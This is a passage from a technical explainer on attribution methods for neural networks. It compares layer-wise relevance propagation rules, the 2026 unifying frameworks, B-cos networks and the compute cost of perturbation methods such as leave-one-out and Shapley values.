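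With a constant denominator, the shares are 0.85 and 0. Both splits conserve relevance, but the half-rule gives the entry 4 a positive score even though that entry lowered the output. To avoid this, the algorithm would have to recognise that these operations together form a normalization layer, which brings back part of the work that rules for single operations were supposed to remove.

DynamicLRP's list includes rules for some larger operations, one for layer normalization and another for a complete attention calculation. It also has rules for the matrix multiplications and softmax that make up attention. If a programmer replaces the single attention operation with its parts, the output stays the same, but the attributions change unless the rules are consistent with each other.

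The user also has to set parameters. Lee and colleagues used the gamma rule with γ = 1 for Llama and γ = 0.001 for question answering. The first setting doubles every positive weight, while the second is almost the same as the 0-rule. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues chose a different combination of rules for each of their single-cell models.

Once someone has chosen a measure of success, a program could search for the best combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of layers. With two possible attention rules in each of 12 layers, there are 2¹² = 4,096 rule sets. Testing each on 100 texts, with 20 deletions in each of two orders, takes more than 16 million forward passes. A search that changes one layer at a time would take far fewer passes, though it could miss the best combination.

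### Unifying frameworks

Two frameworks from 2026 describe many propagation rules in common terms, which might seem to offer another way to derive rules for any architecture.

Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, assign relevance to walks, each of which visits one neuron in every layer between the input and the output. The relevance of all walks sums to 1, and the relevance of any group of neurons is the sum over the walks that pass through it. This makes scores comparable across layers. The framework applies to a plain chain of layers, so other architectures must first be converted, for example by unrolling a recurrent network.

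In the earlier example network, three walks have nonzero relevance for logit A under the 0-rule with winner-take-all pooling. The walk from x₁ through h₂ has a relevance of 1. The two walks from x₂ have relevances of 0.5 through h₂ and −0.5 through h₄. The walks show that the two contributions from x₂ cancel, while an ordinary heatmap shows only its total score of zero.

However, the framework starts from the relevance of each walk, which depends on a propagation rule. With proportional pooling in the example, x₁ receives 1.5 and x₂ receives −0.5. These values also sum to 1 and satisfy the framework equally well. Xiong and colleagues describe the implementation of LRP as specific to each model, and they demonstrate their framework on VGG16, whose layers the classical rules already cover.

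*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) presents attribution as a game between two players who move backward through the network. At each neuron, a player either stops or chooses which input to visit next. A negative weight passes the turn to the opponent. When both players follow their best strategies, the weighted number of visits to each input gives its attribution. For ReLU networks, one version of this game reproduces the gradient and another reproduces every alpha-beta rule, including the one with α = 2 and β = 1, which deep Taylor decomposition does not justify.

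The game also introduces new choices, such as a temperature τ that controls how strongly the players prefer the largest contribution. If two positive terms are 2 and 1, the ordinary alpha-beta rule (τ = 1) divides their positive share in a ratio of 2 to 1. At τ = 0.5, the ratio becomes 4 to 1. Other settings make the players avoid uncertain neurons or smooth their decisions. On ViT-B/16, a version with some of these settings located objects better than all the other methods tested, but localization is only indirect evidence of faithfulness.

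For transformers, the game holds normalization statistics and attention weights constant, as CP-LRP does. Letting gradients pass through the whole attention block lowered the localization score from 0.711 to 0.624. This result supports the choice for that task, but the choice was not derived from the game. Both frameworks clarify what a rule computes and how it relates to other rules, but neither determines which rule a new layer should have.

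### Networks built for decomposition

Instead of finding rules for an existing network, developers can build one that is easier to decompose. B-cos networks, which Böhle, Fritz and Schiele introduced in 2022, replace ordinary weighted sums with a calculation that also depends on how well the input aligns with the weights. With weights w of length 1, a B-cos neuron computes

|cos(x, w)|^(B − 1) · (w · x)

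The cosine is 1 when the input and the weights point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular, so for B greater than 1 the neuron responds most strongly to inputs that align with its weights. If B = 2, w = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1), the weighted sum is 2 and the cosine is 0.894, so the output is their product, 1.79. The first input contributes 1.07 of this and the second 0.72.

A stack of these neurons without biases is equivalent to multiplying the input by a single matrix that depends on the input. The contributions can be read from this matrix and sum exactly to the output. Training also encourages the weights to align with the inputs, which tends to make the matrix resemble the patterns that the network detects.

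This removes the need to design a rule for each layer after training, but the decomposition still depends on a convention. In the example, it treats the cosine of 0.894 as a constant, although both inputs affect it. If the second input fell to zero, the cosine would fall to 0.6 and the output would drop by 1.07 to 0.72, but the decomposition assigns that input a contribution of only 0.72. The approach is also of little use for explaining an existing model, which would need at least some retraining in the new form.

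### The cost of perturbation

Perturbation avoids the need for rules but takes many more runs of the model. For a text of 1,000 tokens, the amounts are:

| Method | Computation |
|---|---|
| LRP | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Integrated gradients, 20 to 300 steps | 20 to 300 forward and backward passes |
| Leave-one-out, blocks of 16 tokens | 64 forward passes |
| Leave-one-out, single tokens | 1,001 forward passes |
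| Shapley values, 100 random orders | 99,902 forward passes |
| Removing every pair of tokens | 499,501 forward passes |
| Exact Shapley values | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ forward passes, or about 10³⁰¹ |

The leave-one-out counts include one run on the original text. For the Shapley values, each random order needs runs on 999 partly filled texts, and all orders share the runs on the full text and the empty one.

The difference in time can be smaller than it appears from the table. The runs are independent, so a computer can process many at once. In a decoder-only language model, changing a token also does not affect the calculations for earlier tokens, and reusing these saves roughly half the work of single-token leave-one-out.

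LRP can also take longer than an ordinary gradient. On ViT-B/16, DynamicLRP needed about 0.10 seconds per iteration and gradient times input about 0.017. Covering each of the image's 196 patches in turn takes 197 forward passes. If one forward pass took a third as long as gradient times input, running all 197 in sequence would take about 1.1 seconds, around 11 times as long as DynamicLRP.

Whether new rules are worth writing therefore depends on how often someone will use them. Explaining ten outputs of an unfamiliar model with 1,000-token inputs takes about 10,000 forward passes with leave-one-out, which may well cost less than a developer's time. Explaining a million outputs would take a billion passes. Even then, perturbation is useful for checking the new rules on a small sample.
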